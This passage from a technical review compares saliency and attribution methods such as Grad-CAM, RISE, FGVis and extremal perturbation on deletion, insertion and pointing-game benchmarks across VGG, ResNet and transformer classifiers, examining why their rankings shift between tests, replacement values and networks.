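The scores from Chowdhury and colleagues are harder to explain. Grad-CAM's deletion score on ResNet50 is much worse than in 2018 (0.223 against 0.1232), while RISE's is slightly better (0.091 against 0.1076). Changing the photographs or the replacement value would normally move both scores in the same direction. Chowdhury and colleagues did use different photographs, from ImageNet's detection challenge, where pictures often contain several objects.

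Their version of RISE may also differ. They describe one set of 6,000 masks for all their experiments, with a keep probability of 0.1 instead of RISE's standard 0.5. If they used those masks for RISE, it had an advantage in this test, since Sakowicz found that hiding more of the image improves RISE's deletion score. That would not explain the poor Grad-CAM score. On VGG16, both methods are close to their 2018 deletion scores, with RISE only 0.001 away, so whatever caused the ResNet50 results did not affect VGG16 as much.

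Insertion scores vary less. Grad-CAM's four results on ResNet50 lie between 0.630 and 0.684, probably in part because insertion tests commonly start from a blurred image. RISE's results range from 0.67 to 0.769. Its 2018 score of 0.7267 looks high beside the 0.67 that Englebert and colleagues got later and the 0.6575 that Sakowicz got on 200 photographs with the default grid and keep probability. Differences in cropping or blur strength could explain the gap, but neither rerun isolates the cause.

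The absolute scores are so unstable that it is better to compare methods only within a study. The table below gives RISE's lead over Grad-CAM wherever one team ran both methods. A positive number means RISE did better on either test.

| Study | Network | RISE's lead, deletion | RISE's lead, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | ResNet50 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| Petsiuk and colleagues | VGG16 | 0.011 | 0.051 |
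| Elliott and colleagues | VGG19bn | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Englebert and colleagues | ResNet50 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Englebert and colleagues | VGG16 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | ResNet50 | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | ResNet101 | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | VGG16 | 0.019 | 0.141 |

RISE leads on insertion in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.141. On deletion it leads in six, ties in one and trails in one. Its advantage is reasonably consistent across the four teams' results, but the evidence is weaker for deletion, where no lead exceeds 0.024 outside the two ResNet50 reruns.

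The FGVis score can't be checked this way because nobody else seems to have run the method on this test. If its score varied between laboratories as much as RISE's has, a lead of 0.043 could disappear or double.

### Errors in copying and naming

Many papers reprint the 2018 scores instead of running the older methods again, and at least one reprinted them wrongly. Hua, Ge and Zhang (2021), in *Interpret the Predictions of Deep Networks via Re-Label Distillation*, give Petsiuk and colleagues as the source of their baseline results but swap the deletion scores of Grad-CAM and the sliding window:

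| Deletion score | Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | Sliding window, ResNet50 | Grad-CAM, VGG16 | Sliding window, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | 0.1232 | 0.1421 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| Hua and colleagues | 0.1421 | 0.1232 | 0.1158 | 0.1087 |

The error is easy to miss because the insertion scores are in the right places. In the deletion rows, it makes Grad-CAM look like the worst method, behind even the sliding window, and more than doubles RISE's apparent lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet50, from 0.0156 to 0.0345. Wagner and colleagues had copied the same figures correctly two years earlier.

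Hua and colleagues name Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbation and FGVis among the eight methods they compare with, but their table of scores omits extremal perturbation, which appears only in a visual comparison. The table reprints FGVis's deletion scores and gives no insertion scores for it. Hua and colleagues claim the best deletion score on ResNet50 for their own method, at 0.0627 against FGVis's 0.0644. A difference of 0.0017 between scores from two separate test programs is far too small to support a ranking.

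The paper's text contains a second error, placing its method slightly behind RISE on insertion for VGG16. In the table, the method leads RISE on VGG16 (0.7981 against 0.6663) and trails it on ResNet50 (0.7190 against 0.7267).

*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) lists Grad-CAM on ResNet50 with a deletion score of 0.181 and an insertion score of 0.174, but these scores are probably for a different method, Guided Grad-CAM. The insertion score is barely a quarter of what every other team found, though the deletion score is unremarkable. The paper's description of the experiment names the Guided Grad-CAM function of Captum, a software library for attribution methods. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map, so the result consists mostly of fine edges. The table above omits both scores for this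 reason.

### Recent runs, and the gap at ResNet34

Most of the scores that papers still quote date from 2018 and 2019, for networks that were already three to five years old. The 2026 results from Kowsar and colleagues at least show that Grad-CAM's old scores were not due to chance. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, its insertion score on ResNet50 was 0.630, the best of the 11 methods, and its deletion score was 0.165, the worst. Unlike Petsiuk and colleagues, Kowsar and colleagues also name the exact version of the ResNet50 weights they downloaded, which anyone repeating the test would need.

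Newer work often uses vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. These models divide the photograph into square patches and process each patch using information from all the others. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) compares RISE (2018) with a new method called ADAPT-CAM on 500 ImageNet photographs. On the transformer ViT-B/16, RISE scored 0.734 on insertion and 0.484 on deletion, while ADAPT-CAM scored 0.754 and 0.352. On DINOv2, another transformer, RISE's deletion score was 0.315 and ADAPT-CAM's was 0.104. RISE had the best score of the older methods in all three comparisons.

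Scores for transformers are also hard to compare between papers. In that study, RISE had the best deletion score of the older methods on ViT-B/16, at 0.484, but Kowsar and colleagues report 0.138 for Grad-CAM on a transformer of the same design and patch size. Without a shared protocol, readers cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the methods.

For ResNet34, the closest results are in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which reports deletion and insertion scores for DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. All three methods assign importance to individual pixels, and their scores cannot substitute for scores for Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbation or FGVis.

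Any ResNet34 score inferred from the ResNet50 scores would be a guess, even though both networks have a 7 by 7 final grid and the same kind of skip connections. Scores can vary widely between ResNets, even within a single study. When Chowdhury and colleagues ran RISE on two of them, its deletion score rose from 0.091 on ResNet50 to 0.150 on ResNet101, and its lead over Grad-CAM shrank from 0.132 to 0.024.

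Computing time does not prevent a proper test. With the settings described earlier, making all four maps for one photograph takes about 25,000 passes through the network, and scoring them on both tests takes another 1,800. Testing 2,000 photographs would therefore take about 53 million passes, roughly a twentieth of the number Pihlgren and Främling used on the parts of RISE.

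## Why does the ranking change between deletion and insertion?

Imagine a classifier that only adds up its pixels, so that replacing pixel $i$ lowers the score by a fixed amount $c_i$ whatever has happened to the rest of the image. Suppose both tests also use the same replacement value. After the $k$ top-ranked pixels, the deletion reading $d_k$ and the insertion reading $s_k$ are

$$d_k = f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i, \qquad s_k = f(r) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i$$

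where $f(x)$ is the score of the intact image and $f(r)$ the score once every pixel has its replacement value. The sums cancel, so $d_k + s_k$ is the same for every map. Whatever a map gains on one test it also gains on the other, and the two rankings are identical.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) bases its proofs on a classifier of this kind. Real tests differ from this setup in two ways. Pixels interact in a network, so the effect of removing one depends on which others remain, and the softmax adds more interactions. The usual tests also replace pixels with grey in deletion but with blur in insertion.

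### Scattered pixels and compact regions

Map resolution affects deletion and insertion in opposite ways because a network starts by combining pixels in small neighbourhoods. The first layer of VGG16 applies its filters to windows of 3 by 3 pixels. Greying out every third pixel in every third row removes one pixel in nine, but it puts a grey pixel in every window. Greying out a solid square of the same area, about 75 pixels a side, changes only 12 per cent of the windows.

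Insertion restores the same pixels to a blurred image. The scattered pixels complete no windows, while the square completes almost 11 per cent of them. These windows are all next to each other, so later layers can combine them into parts of an object. Intact windows are only a rough measure of evidence, but published scores show the same pattern.

Englebert and colleagues compared 16 methods, including several that score individual pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Input × gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the photograph.

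| Method | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Input × gradient | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Sliding window | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

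Of the 16 methods, Integrated Gradients and input × gradient had the two best deletion scores and the two worst insertion scores on both networks. Both tests used the same blur, so a difference in replacement value cannot explain the reversal.

Englebert and colleagues go too far in calling the good deletion scores of gradient methods trivial. They reason that these methods mark the pixels that most affect the output, and that deletion measures the effect of removing those pixels. But a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the intact photograph, while the test replaces thousands of whole pixels, and the two effects need not agree. SmoothGrad also relies on gradients, yet it did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests on VGG16.

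In the same study, Englebert and colleagues also built maps from one layer at a time. On VGG16, a map from the last convolutional layer, with its 14 by 14 grid, scored 0.18 on deletion and 0.60 on insertion. One layer group earlier, at 28 by 28, deletion improved to 0.14 but insertion fell to 0.54. At 56 by 56, deletion stayed at 0.14 and insertion fell to 0.48. At full resolution, deletion worsened to 0.23 and insertion was 0.49. However, maps from earlier layers are also less specific to the class, so the experiment changes both resolution and class specificity.

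A cleaner experiment comes from *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. Its method finds a small change to the photograph that alters the classifier's decision, with a penalty for disturbing the network's inner activations, and scores each pixel by how much it changed. Elliott, Law and Russell then blurred the finished map by different amounts and tested each version on VGG19bn:

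| Blur of the map (standard deviation in pixels) | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

The classifier, the photographs and the underlying map stay the same here. Blurring only spreads each peak over its neighbours, so high-ranked pixels form clumps. Without any blur, the method had the best deletion score in the comparison, but its insertion score beat only the plain gradient among the existing methods. With a blur of 5 pixels, it tied with RISE on deletion and finished slightly ahead of extremal perturbation on insertion. Because a few pixels of blur can change the ranking this much, the ranking is a poor guide to which method found the right evidence.

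Fine detail does not have to lower the insertion score, though. Englebert and colleagues' Poly-CAM enlarges the coarse map from the last layer in steps and multiplies it by finer activation maps from earlier layers. A normalisation step keeps the total importance of each block of the coarse map roughly the same. On VGG16, the refinement improved deletion from 0.18 to 0.15 and insertion from 0.60 to 0.61. The handicap in insertion therefore seems to come from scattering the top-ranked pixels, which high resolution only makes possible.

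Resolution matters most for FGVis, which has the finest maps of the four methods and no published insertion score. Most of its highlighted pixels lie on edges, so its maps are probably closer to gradient maps than to Poly-CAM's. It would therefore probably score below Grad-CAM and RISE on insertion. If so, blurring its maps slightly would improve its insertion score but reduce its lead on deletion. Both predictions are inferences that nobody appears to have tested. Resolution explains much less about Grad-CAM and RISE, whose maps are similarly coarse.

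### Methods that solve the test they take

The methods also differ in how closely their objectives resemble the tests. For the classifier that adds up its pixels, the resemblance is exact. Let pixel $i$ have the value $x_i$, the weight $w_i$ and the blurred value $b_i$. Grey is zero after normalisation, so replacing the pixel with grey lowers the score by $x_i w_i$, and replacing it with its blurred value lowers the score by $(x_i - b_i)\,w_i$.

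| Method | Result in an additive classifier | Test for which this is the best order |
|---|---|---|
| FGVis, deletion game | removes every pixel with $x_i w_i > \lambda$ | deletion with grey |
| RISE | ranks pixels by $x_i w_i$ | deletion with grey |
| Extremal perturbation | keeps the pixels with the largest $(x_i - b_i)\,w_i$ | insertion from blur |
| Grad-CAM | depends on the chosen layer | neither |

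Picard and colleagues prove the result for RISE. The same reasoning gives the entries for FGVis and extremal perturbation if we ignore the smoothness of extremal masks and FGVis uses the raw score instead of the probability. In this case, FGVis only separates the pixels into two groups, so it identifies the right pixels to remove first but doesn't rank them.

The actual scores only partly match this table. FGVis does very well on deletion, as expected, because the search Wagner and colleagues ran for the benchmark tries to make the class score collapse by replacing image content with grey, which deletion also rewards. The two problems differ slightly, since the search can dim single colours and makes all its changes at once, while the deletion test removes whole pixels in sequence and scores the entire curve.

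Extremal perturbation trailed Grad-CAM on both tests on VGG19bn. The gap was smaller on insertion, which its objective resembles, but a method tuned to insertion should have won that test. Compact regions alone would produce the same pattern. RISE fits the prediction even less well, because its lead over Grad-CAM is more consistent on insertion than on deletion. One likely reason is that RISE scores regions with about half of the image hidden, which is more like rebuilding an image than damaging one, even though the masks use grey.

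Poly-CAM provides a more direct check because it has variants that differ only in how they weight the network's channels. One variant gives a channel more weight if revealing the area where it is active raises the class probability, and another does so if hiding that area lowers it. On ResNet50, the revealing variant did better on insertion (0.67 against 0.66) and the hiding variant did better on deletion (0.27 against 0.29), as expected if methods do best on the test that matches their objective. On VGG16, the hiding variant won both tests. The gaps are only one or two hundredths, so this is weak support at best.

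The maps from the two variants highlight different parts of an image. For a photograph of a crane, the hiding variant emphasised the hook and the revealing variant the mast and jib. The hiding variant also marked background more often, such as part of a mountain behind a barn. Background may support a prediction only when the object is also present. Englebert and colleagues conclude that the importance of a group of pixels can depend on whether it is removed or inserted, which no single map can express.

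Wagner and colleagues found something similar with FGVis on GoogLeNet. To stop the network from recognising a hockey puck, the deletion game also had to remove the players' pixels. The players were evidence for "hockey puck", presumably because pucks and players appear together in the training photographs. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient region could leave the players out. Both maps would be correct, since one shows what must be removed to prevent recognition and the other shows what is enough to produce it.

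#### Is it unfair to optimise the test?

One could argue that FGVis's deletion score is legitimate. If a pixel's importance is how much the classifier's confidence drops without it, FGVis measures importance directly by searching for the most damaging removal. Grad-CAM only estimates importance from the last layer, so it should score worse. There is also no ground truth that could show FGVis is optimizing for the wrong target.

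The opposing argument is that a benchmark is informative only if a method could have failed it. Once a search has minimised the class probability under grey replacement, a low probability mainly shows that the search worked, and it could also result from the network's weakness to grey specks.

The second argument is stronger because methods that optimise the deletion score restrict their search to avoid minimising it by exploiting artefacts. If the score were the same as importance, the map with the lowest possible score would be the best explanation, and this restriction would be unnecessary. FGVis, for example, uses a gradient filter, which it would not need if any removal that lowered the probability counted as an explanation. The deletion objective is reasonable, but a map that optimises it has to be evaluated with a different test. For FGVis, insertion is the obvious first candidate.

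### Learning the order directly

*Learn to Rank* (2026) takes the optimisation further than FGVis. It trains a second network, called AHA, to produce an attribution map for a fixed classifier in one pass. Leaving aside a small penalty on isolated peaks, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{deletion} - \text{insertion}$$

with equal weight on the two scores. Training therefore pushes deletion down and insertion up at the same time, whereas the search in FGVis pursues only one of them.

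Sorting gives no useful gradient for training, because a tiny change in a pixel's score either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. AHA replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region might count as 70 per cent third and 30 per cent fourth. Adding up a region's shares of the first $k$ places gives the fraction of it to remove at step $k$. These fractions change gradually with the scores, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network.

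AHA's training ranks square regions on grids from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28, even though the finished map has a value for every pixel. *Learn to Rank* uses regions because pixel-level training would take more computation and could exploit fine artefacts that target weaknesses of the particular architecture.

On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, AHA scored 0.174 on deletion and Grad-CAM 0.275 (lower is better), averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements. But Grad-CAM scored better on insertion, with 0.627 against 0.591. Three extra optimisation steps for each photograph improved AHA to 0.158 on deletion and 0.608 on insertion, still below Grad-CAM's insertion score. AHA was trained on both scores with equal weight, so the training objective is unlikely to explain why it beat Grad-CAM's coarse map on only one of them. The result is consistent with the idea that deletion favours detailed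 maps. Imperfect optimisation could also be responsible, since the insertion gap narrowed with more steps.

*Learn to Rank* also tests AHA on two measures not used in its training. ROAD fills removed regions by noisy interpolation from their surroundings, and MAS takes into account the size of the scores as well as their order. On a vision transformer, AHA had the best ROAD result of four methods, though by a small margin (0.555 against 0.543), and came second on MAS. The gains carry over to these related tests, which is some evidence that they don't come only from tuning to the measures used in training. *Learn to Rank* still describes deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality.

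### Grey, blur and noise

The choice of replacement value can change the best pixel order even when pixels do not interact. Suppose an additive classifier has two pixels, A with a value of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and B with a value of 0.2 and a weight of 4. Setting each to zero lowers the score by 1.8 for A and 0.8 for B, so A should come first. Darkening each by 0.5 lowers the score by 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B, so B should come first. Ranking pixels by gradient times pixel value therefore gives the best order when pixels are set to zero, while ranking by the gradient alone gives the best order when they are darkened by a fixed amount.

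Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this. When zero replaces the pixels, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, the sliding window and RISE have the best possible order. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to the pixels.

The second proof contains a sign error. The noise it uses brightens pixels on average, so it raises the score wherever the weight is positive. Starting with the largest weights therefore produces the worst deletion curve rather than the best. The result would hold for noise that darkens pixels on average. The wider point still holds, because the best order depends only on $w_i$ for this kind of noise but on $x_i w_i$ in the other case.

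Deleting to grey but inserting from a blurred image can affect colour in particular. Blurring barely changes a pixel in the middle of an evenly coloured area, so the colour is already there when insertion starts, and highlighting it adds little to a map's score. Deletion to grey removes the colour. The yellow in FGVis's school-bus maps would therefore count in deletion but be mostly present at the start of insertion. This is another inference, but it would be easy to check by running both tests with the same replacement value.

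#### How unstable are the rankings?

In their main experiment, Picard and colleagues tested a range of attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 11 replacement values, including zero, average colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value under deletion, but much less under insertion. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less stable than on the ResNet.

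They do not treat insertion's steadiness as an advantage. To measure distribution shift, they computed the distance from each altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Their explanation is that every insertion test starts from an image unlike the training data and rewards whichever map makes it resemble that data soonest, whatever the replacement value.

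Part of the contrast between deletion and insertion comes from the shape of their curves. A good deletion curve falls early, so most of its area lies in the first steps, when the photograph is nearly intact. An insertion curve has no such early peak, and its area is spread over many more altered images.

The results in *Learn to Rank* suggest that the instability has limits. The paper gives separate scores with black, grey and blur for nine methods on a vision transformer, including AHA without its extra steps. All nine deletion scores rise from black to grey to blur, but only one pair of adjacent methods swaps places on deletion and one pair on insertion. Picard and colleagues used a wider range of replacements, including noise and shuffled pixels, which probably explains much of the difference. Rankings may therefore look stable across the three common replacements but change with a less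 common one.

No such comparison includes FGVis. FGVis replaces pixels with grey during its search, so its deletion score should look best when the test also uses grey. Blurring scattered edge pixels replaces each with a mixture of its surroundings, which does less damage than a grey speck, so FGVis's lead would probably shrink in a deletion test that used blur.

#### A replacement made for each network

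Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing images unlike the training data. None of the standard choices did both, because those that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training distribution. Several standard choices also introduced evidence for a class, since the ResNet50 confidently assigned a class to images containing only the replacement.

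Filling the gaps with a generative model does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a map correctly marks the snow, the generative model would fill the gap with more snow, and the evidence would remain. In another example, two very different masks led to almost the same reconstructed image, so they would have received similar deletion scores.

Their remedy is to compute one replacement image for each network. It borrows from feature visualisation, which optimises an image to produce chosen activations inside a network. Here the target is zero activation in the layer before the final one:

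$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right) \right\rVert^2$$

where $f_\ell$ is the network up to that layer and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of frequencies back into an image. The strengths $r$ of the frequencies are fixed at their average over the data set, so that the result keeps some of the statistics of natural photographs, and the search changes only their phases $\varphi$. If the activations reach zero, only the constants in the final layer determine the logits.

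The resulting images looked very different from network to network, and they offered a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data. But several limits remain:

- The search may stop before it reaches zero, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
- A photograph with pieces of another image in it still has broken structure, even if the network treats both images as ordinary.
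- Scores for VGG16 and ResNet50 would use different replacements, which makes them harder to compare.
- Picard and colleagues report no ranking of attribution methods with the new replacement, so it is unclear whether it makes deletion more stable or which method would lead.

### What insertion minus deletion hides

Papers often settle the disagreement by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. If both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels, the result is the score for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first minus the score for removing the highest-ranked first, so a random order scores zero on average. If deletion uses grey and insertion uses blur, a random order no longer averages zero, because starting from a blurred image raises the insertion score for every map.

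Two methods can also have the same difference between insertion and deletion scores for different reasons, as in the four-patch example, where two different maps tied. On ResNet50, Englebert and colleagues report nearly equal differences for Integrated Gradients (0.36) and Grad-CAM (0.35). Integrated Gradients has the better deletion score (0.16 against 0.31, where lower is better), so it is much better at finding pixels whose loss ruins the prediction. Grad-CAM has the better insertion score (0.65 against 0.52), so it is much better at finding pixels that restore the prediction. On ConvNeXt, AHA has a larger difference than Grad-CAM, 0.417 against 0.352, even though it does worse on insertion.

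Insertion and deletion can influence the combined ranking unequally even when they have equal weight. Across the 16 methods on VGG16, insertion scores span 0.25 and deletion scores only 0.13, so insertion affects the ranking more. On ResNet50, both span 0.20, so their influence is similar.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed using the difference between insertion and deletion scores, which they call symmetric relevance gain, to make rankings depend less on the replacement value. It did so in their tests, but when Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 replacement values, the rankings again changed with the replacement value. They attribute the earlier success to replacement values that removed little information.

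## Why does the ranking change between VGG16, ResNet34 and other classifiers?

The ranking of the methods can reverse when only the classifier changes. Fong and colleagues used one code base, TorchRay, to test Grad-CAM, RISE and extremal perturbation with the pointing game on VGG16 and ResNet50. Their scores are percentages of hits on two sets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO.

| Photographs | Network | Grad-CAM | RISE | Extremal perturbation |
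|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, all | VGG16 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| VOC 2007, all | ResNet50 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| VOC 2007, difficult | VGG16 | 74.0 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| VOC 2007, difficult | ResNet50 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| COCO, all | VGG16 | 54.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| COCO, all | ResNet50 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 56.5 |

On the full VOC set, extremal perturbation ranks first on VGG16 and Grad-CAM last, but Grad-CAM ranks first on ResNet50. The set has 4,952 photographs, so each figure has a sampling error of about half a point. The gap of 0.3 points between RISE and Grad-CAM on VGG16 is too small to be meaningful, but the gaps of 1.4 and 1.5 points between Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation are probably real. On COCO, Grad-CAM ranks first on both networks, so the reversal does not occur there.

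This test shows that a ranking from one classifier may not hold on another, but it measures localisation, so it doesn't show that Grad-CAM became more faithful on ResNet50. Several properties of the networks could also change the rankings on deletion and insertion.

### Grad-CAM and the last grid

Grad-CAM is the only one of the four methods whose resolution depends on the network, so moving from VGG16 to a ResNet cuts its grid from 14 by 14 cells to 7 by 7. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues warn in *SWAG* that cells this large can make an explanation inaccurate or even misleading.

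Suppose all the evidence for a class lies in one patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and the class probability stays at 0.9 until the whole patch is gone. A VGG16 cell covers 0.5 per cent of the image, so with a perfect map on that grid, the patch can be gone after 0.5 per cent of the pixels are deleted. A ResNet cell covers 2 per cent, so the patch may not be gone until 2 per cent are deleted. This delay adds at most 0.9 × 0.015, or about 0.014, to the deletion score. RISE's 2018 lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet50 was only slightly larger, at 0.016. Insertion has the same delay in this example, but in real photographs the extra pixels around the patch help the network recognise it.

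The layers after the grid have the opposite effect. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients loses nothing in a ResNet but is only an approximation in VGG16, which has three fully connected layers. AlexNet, an older network, also ends in three such layers. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues report that Grad-CAM hit the object in 64.5 per cent of cases on AlexNet, compared with 88 to 93 per cent on four other ordinary networks. RISE and extremal perturbation reached about 89 per cent on AlexNet, so the classifier's poor quality can't fully explain Grad-CAM's low score.

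Together, the two effects would fit the pointing-game results. On VOC, Grad-CAM gained 3.8 points from VGG16 to ResNet50, far more than the other two methods. On COCO, where the objects are smaller, it gained 3.1 points, the least of the three. A coarse grid should matter more for small objects. Fong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

### Grid patterns in the gradients

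ResNets mostly shrink their feature maps with strided convolutions, which move the filter two cells at a time, whereas VGG16 uses pooling. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) shows how a stride of two puts a checkerboard pattern into the gradient. In its example, a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over a 16 by 16 pixel image in steps of two. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1, although all the pixels have the same value.

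A 3 by 3 filter with a stride of two also uses its input cells unevenly. Away from the border, a quarter of the cells contribute to four outputs, half contribute to two and a quarter to only one. Pooling in VGG16 is uneven too, since the gradient flows only through the largest response in each block. But the position of that response depends on the photograph, so no regular grid appears.

The pattern affects the four methods differently:

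- FGVis sends its gradients back through every strided layer and gives each pixel its own value, so the grid shows up in its masks.
- Extremal perturbation also sends gradients back to the image, but its smooth discs average over the pattern.
- Grad-CAM stops at the last grid, and its gradients never pass through the strided layers before it.
- RISE computes no gradients.

Wagner and colleagues left open whether the grid in FGVis's masks is faithful or an artefact. Herdt and colleagues ran a relevant experiment with another method, DeepLift, which traces the difference between an image and a reference image back through the network. They removed the checkerboard without changing the classifier by averaging the gradients at each strided layer after the first over four small shifts. On average across three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, this improved the insertion score by 0.84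 per cent but worsened the deletion score by 16.2 per cent.

The checkerboard had therefore been improving DeepLift's deletion score. The network may depend more on some pixels than on their neighbours, which is how Herdt and colleagues explain a similar result. If so, the grid in FGVis's masks would be partly faithful. However, smoothing tends to worsen the deletion score of almost any fine-grained map, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

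FGVis may benefit from the pattern. From VGG16 to ResNet50, the deletion scores of RISE and Grad-CAM rose by 10 and 13 per cent in the 2018 comparison, while FGVis's rose by only 1 per cent. A method that can pick out the pixels a ResNet samples most heavily would have an advantage on ResNet50 that it lacks on VGG16. This explanation is speculative because the scores come from separate test programs.

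### Dividing by the initial confidence

A more confident network tends to have larger areas in both tests. Dividing each area by the probability the network gives the intact photograph removes the simplest part of this effect.

Dividing the deletion score by the network's starting score can change which network looks better. Suppose a method scores 0.12 on deletion with a network that starts at 0.9, and 0.09 with a network that starts at 0.6. Lower scores are better, so the second network looks better before the division. Afterward the scores are 0.133 and 0.150, and the first network looks better.

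For one photograph and one network, the division cannot change the order of the methods, because it divides all their scores by the same number. After averaging over photographs, it can. In this invented example, lower is better:

| | Initial probability | Method X | Method Y | X, divided | Y, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Photograph 2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
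| Average | | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Method X has the better raw average, but method Y has the better average when each score is divided by the network's initial probability for that photograph. Dividing by 0.3 more than triples a score, so the photograph on which the network was unsure counts for much more. The order can reverse this way only if the initial probabilities vary and each method does better on some of the photographs. Dividing the average score by the average initial probability can't change the order.

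Dividing by the initial probability would probably matter more on VGG16 than on ResNet50. In Wagner and colleagues' entropy measurements, VGG16 was less confident than ResNet50 on intact photographs, and its confidence varied more, with a standard deviation in entropy of 1.22 across photographs, against 0.91 for ResNet50. The raw average favours methods that do well on easy photographs, while a few photographs with very low initial probabilities can dominate the divided average, so neither is the correct one.

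### What a network makes of a grey image

Given a plain grey image, VGG16 spreads its output more evenly across classes than ResNet50 does (an entropy of 6.31 against 5.09), and other networks differ even more. Wagner and colleagues measured 6.90 on AlexNet, almost the maximum, and 4.08 on GoogLeNet, about the entropy of an even spread over 59 classes.

On average, this can hardly raise the end of the deletion curve on ResNet50, because the probabilities for a grey image add up to 1 over all classes. If each of the 1,000 classes is the target equally often, the curves end at an average of 0.001 on any network. ImageNet's validation set comes close to this condition because it has the same number of photographs for each class.

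This affects individual classes and the path of the curve. If grey counts as evidence for a class, photographs of that class may keep a high probability as pixels are removed, however well the map ranks those pixels. For other classes, the spreading grey raises competing logits and lowers the target's probability. Nourelahi and colleagues give the example of matchsticks, since removed pixels can look like the darkness around a lit match.

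This could change the ranking of the methods because a large grey area looks more like a plain grey image than scattered specks do. ResNet50's response to grey may therefore affect the compact maps of Grad-CAM and RISE differently from the fine maps of FGVis. It also affects how RISE and FGVis make their maps, since both replace pixels with grey.

Extremal perturbation depends on how the classifier responds to blur. On heavily blurred photographs, ResNet50's output has the same entropy as an even spread over 25 classes, while VGG16's matches an even spread over about 125. If ResNet50 still favours the right class on many blurred photographs, keeping a region sharp changes the score less, so the search has a weaker signal for choosing between regions. However, entropy doesn't show whether the favoured classes are right, and no experiment seems to have isolated this effect on the ranking.

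### Twelve networks and nine methods

Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on 12 networks. Theirs is the widest comparison that includes Grad-CAM, RISE and extremal perturbation, but it omits FGVis. They used five architectures with ordinary training, the same five with adversarial training, and two ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of real and adversarial images. None is a VGG16 or a ResNet34. For each architecture, they used 2,000 photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarially trained version classified correctly. The table gives the results for the networks with ordinary training.

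| Network | Deletion: Grad-CAM | RISE | Extremal | Insertion: Grad-CAM | RISE | Extremal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.084 | 0.579 | 0.643 | 0.627 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.670 | 0.708 | 0.682 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.115 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.112 | 0.742 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.822 | 0.842 | 0.832 |

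RISE has the best deletion score on four networks, but on DenseNet-161 it has the worst of the three methods and Grad-CAM has the best. RISE also has the best insertion score on four networks, with MobileNet-v2 as the exception. That exception looks doubtful, because on a separate sample of random photographs RISE had the best insertion score on MobileNet-v2, with 0.507 against 0.479 for extremal perturbation and 0.470 for Grad-CAM.

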